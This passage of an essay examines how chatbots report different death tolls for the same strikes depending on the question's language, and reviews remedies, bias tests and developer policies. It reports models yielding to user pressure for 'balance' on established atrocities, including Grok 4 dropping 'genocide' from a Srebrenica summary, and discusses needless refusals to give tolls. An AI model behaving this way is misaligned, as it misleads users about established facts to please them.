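There is some indirect evidence that these differences could affect users. Chupilkin cites one experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded people in structured online debates, and another in which biased AI systems amplified people's biases. But a debate gives a model many chances to argue its case, while a person who looks up a death toll may read one number and forget it.

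A direct experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit Hebrew and Arabic speakers and randomly show each person an answer that gives either 8 or 12 deaths for the same strike. A week later, they could ask participants how many people had died and whether the strike was justified. They would have to compare the two groups within each language, because Hebrew and Arabic speakers already disagree about the war for many other reasons.

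Even if beliefs did change, the harm would depend on what people would otherwise have read. Turkish newspapers almost never gave death tolls for the Turkish strikes in the study. A Turkish speaker who gets a toll of three from a chatbot, when the true toll is five, may still learn more than they would have from the newspapers. Steinert and Kazenwadel acknowledge that new sources of information could have a calming effect if they bring beliefs closer together. For now, their claim about how the differences between languages affect users is a plausible guess, although they have measured the differences themselves.

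### Five ways to answer a question about Sinjar

Developers can fix answers that contradict each other without waiting for proof of harm. The 2018 strike on Sinjar is a useful test case because it has two published tolls, one death in a Turkish report and five in GED. The GED figure is not the Kurdish side's own claim. The two tolls may also cover different things. For instance, the Turkish report may have mentioned only the person the aircraft was targeting.

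A chatbot could give the same answer in every language by translating each question into English, answering it and translating the answer back. Turkish and Kurdish speakers would then both read "five". This would remove most of the gap, though translation errors and random variation would still cause some differences. If the model confused the Sinjar strike with a deadlier one, however, everyone would get the same wrong toll.

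The chatbot could give a range and name its sources, by writing that a Turkish news report gave one death and that the Uppsala dataset gives five. The names matter more than the range, because "between one and five people died" sounds like an expert's margin of error, when two sources give different counts and nobody has proposed three. A good answer would also give the date of each count and say whether it includes fighters.

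**Searching in both sides' languages.** Steinert and Kazenwadel note that giving a model relevant documents is a promising way to improve its answers about rare facts. For Sinjar, a Turkish search might find the report of one death, and one in English, Kurdish or Arabic might find a higher number. The chatbot would still need to report the disagreement, which models rarely did in Östling and Kurfalı's experiment with conflicting articles. Because so little Kurdish text exists online, a Kurdish search that finds nothing would not be evidence that nobody died.

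**Declining to give a toll** would be a poor choice for Sinjar, since two published figures exist and a user could learn from both. It makes more sense for a strike on a village that no source describes in detail.

How a chatbot declines to give a death toll also matters. "I can't find a reliable toll for this strike" leaves open the possibility that people died, while "I have no record of such a strike" may persuade a user that nothing happened. If a chatbot declined in Turkish but not in Kurdish, its answer would still depend on the language of the question.

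Developers could run **routine tests in matched languages**. These wouldn't change an answer by themselves, but they would show when the other measures had failed. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) offers a method to copy. It gave seven open models legal questions about invented attacks, then asked again with the attacking country and the target swapped. An AI judge scored the difference in treatment between the two versions from 0 to 15. If a model refused to answer or rejected the scenario as false for only one country, that counted as unequal treatment. A test of death tolls should treat one-sided denials the same way.

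The researchers also included fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict, to measure the models' baseline inconsistency. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Rewording only the opening sentence of a question changed the answers substantially, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points to the difference.

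Developers could ask about Sinjar 50 times in Turkish, 50 times in slightly reworded Turkish and 50 times in Kurdish. If the chatbot answered "one" 30 times in the original Turkish, 28 times in the reworded Turkish and five times in Kurdish, the language would clearly be making a difference that rewording doesn't. Developers would also need to check the answers against an outside record, since the chatbot could repeat the same wrong figure in both languages.

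These remedies work best together. A chatbot that searched in several languages, named its sources and gave everyone the same figures would treat Turkish and Kurdish speakers equally while still showing that the sources disagree.

### The case against one answer for everyone

If a chatbot gave the same answer in every language, that answer would often come from English. Steinert and Kazenwadel cite estimates that English makes up more than half of the training data. Working out every answer in English would give all users the blind spots of the English-language press, including the uneven doubt about death tolls that AlShebli and colleagues found at some outlets. Arabic speakers would lose access to Arabic reporting without knowing it.

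*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) treats defaulting to the views of majorities and elites, mostly Western or English-speaking ones, as a harmful pattern in its own right in its tests.

Giving the same answer in every language can also hide a real dispute. If a Turkish speaker reads only "five", they don't learn that a newspaper in their own language reported one death, so they can't ask why. If they later come across the lower figure, they may decide the chatbot lied to them.

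Although people can reasonably disagree about who is responsible for a war, a strike kills a definite number of people, so one and five can't both be the full toll for Sinjar. Naming the sources helps users get closer to the truth, but it shouldn't lead a chatbot to give every claim equal space. If an army reported no deaths and a human rights group had published the names of two dead men, a fair answer would give both claims and make clear that the second had much better support.

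This may be hard for chatbots when a user pushes for balance. Kryshtal ran 90 conversations, each with three user messages, on each of nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. In some of them, the user asked for a "balanced" treatment of atrocities whose facts or legal responsibility were already established. Five of the nine configurations failed 80–100% of the time. When asked to make a summary of the Srebrenica genocide more neutral, Grok 4 removed "genocide" from the title and presented the courts' finding as one perspective among several.

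These percentages are based on few conversations. The 90 conversations consist of 15 basic scenarios and five variations on each, so a failure rate of 80% under pressure means 12 of 15 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. With extended thinking, it was the only model that did as well under pressure as it did without pressure, and that result would be more convincing with a judge from another company. The overall pattern is easier to trust because the judge's scoring was calibrated against blind ratings by two peacebuilding practitioners.

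A definite number of people died in Sinjar, but that doesn't mean anyone has counted them correctly. When the evidence is thin, a single number would suggest false certainty, and a range of estimates with their sources is more accurate. A chatbot should therefore give one figure only when the evidence supports it, whatever the language of the question.

### What developers promise and what they test

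OpenAI has come closest to promising this in writing. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how it adapts ChatGPT for particular countries, such as a version for students in Estonia. These adaptations may change the language or tone, but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

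That promise is about changes OpenAI makes on purpose. The gap in GPT-3.5's death tolls was an accident of how the model learned, so OpenAI can keep its promise not to alter the facts for Turkey even if its model gives different facts in Turkish.

A more general rule appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out how its models should behave. In a passage on flattery, the October 2025 version says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases an objective question. Asking in another language is arguably just another way of phrasing it. The document also tells models to:

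- rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions
- give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it
- avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view
- discuss a topic even if it is sensitive or controversial.

For Sinjar, these rules favour two attributed figures, with more weight on the better-supported one, over either a refusal or an even split.

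According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the document clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for death tolls because a question about how many people a strike killed assumes that the strike happened. A model that corrects false premises will help a user who has the wrong date, but it could also wrongly "correct" an accurate premise in a Turkish question if it has little information about the strike in that language.

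Anthropic introduced a test of political even-handedness in 2025. Kryshtal describes its aim as having models avoid partisan positions and present several perspectives on contested questions. Kryshtal considers this suitable for ordinary politics but not for conflicts in which international law has already assigned responsibility, because balance can do harm there.

Published tests cover less than the promises do. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased from five political positions ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". OpenAI drew the topics from American party platforms and cultural debates and began with US English. It reports early signs that the same types of bias appear in other regions, but gives no scores by language. It also left out web search, which a current chatbot would usually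 use to find recent death tolls.

On this test, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any political bias. Neither result is much evidence about death tolls, because the grader, itself a GPT-5 model, looks for things like personal opinions, loaded language and one-sided coverage. A Hebrew answer that calmly reported eight deaths and an Arabic answer that calmly reported 12 for the same strike could both pass. A grader would have to read the two answers together to catch the difference.
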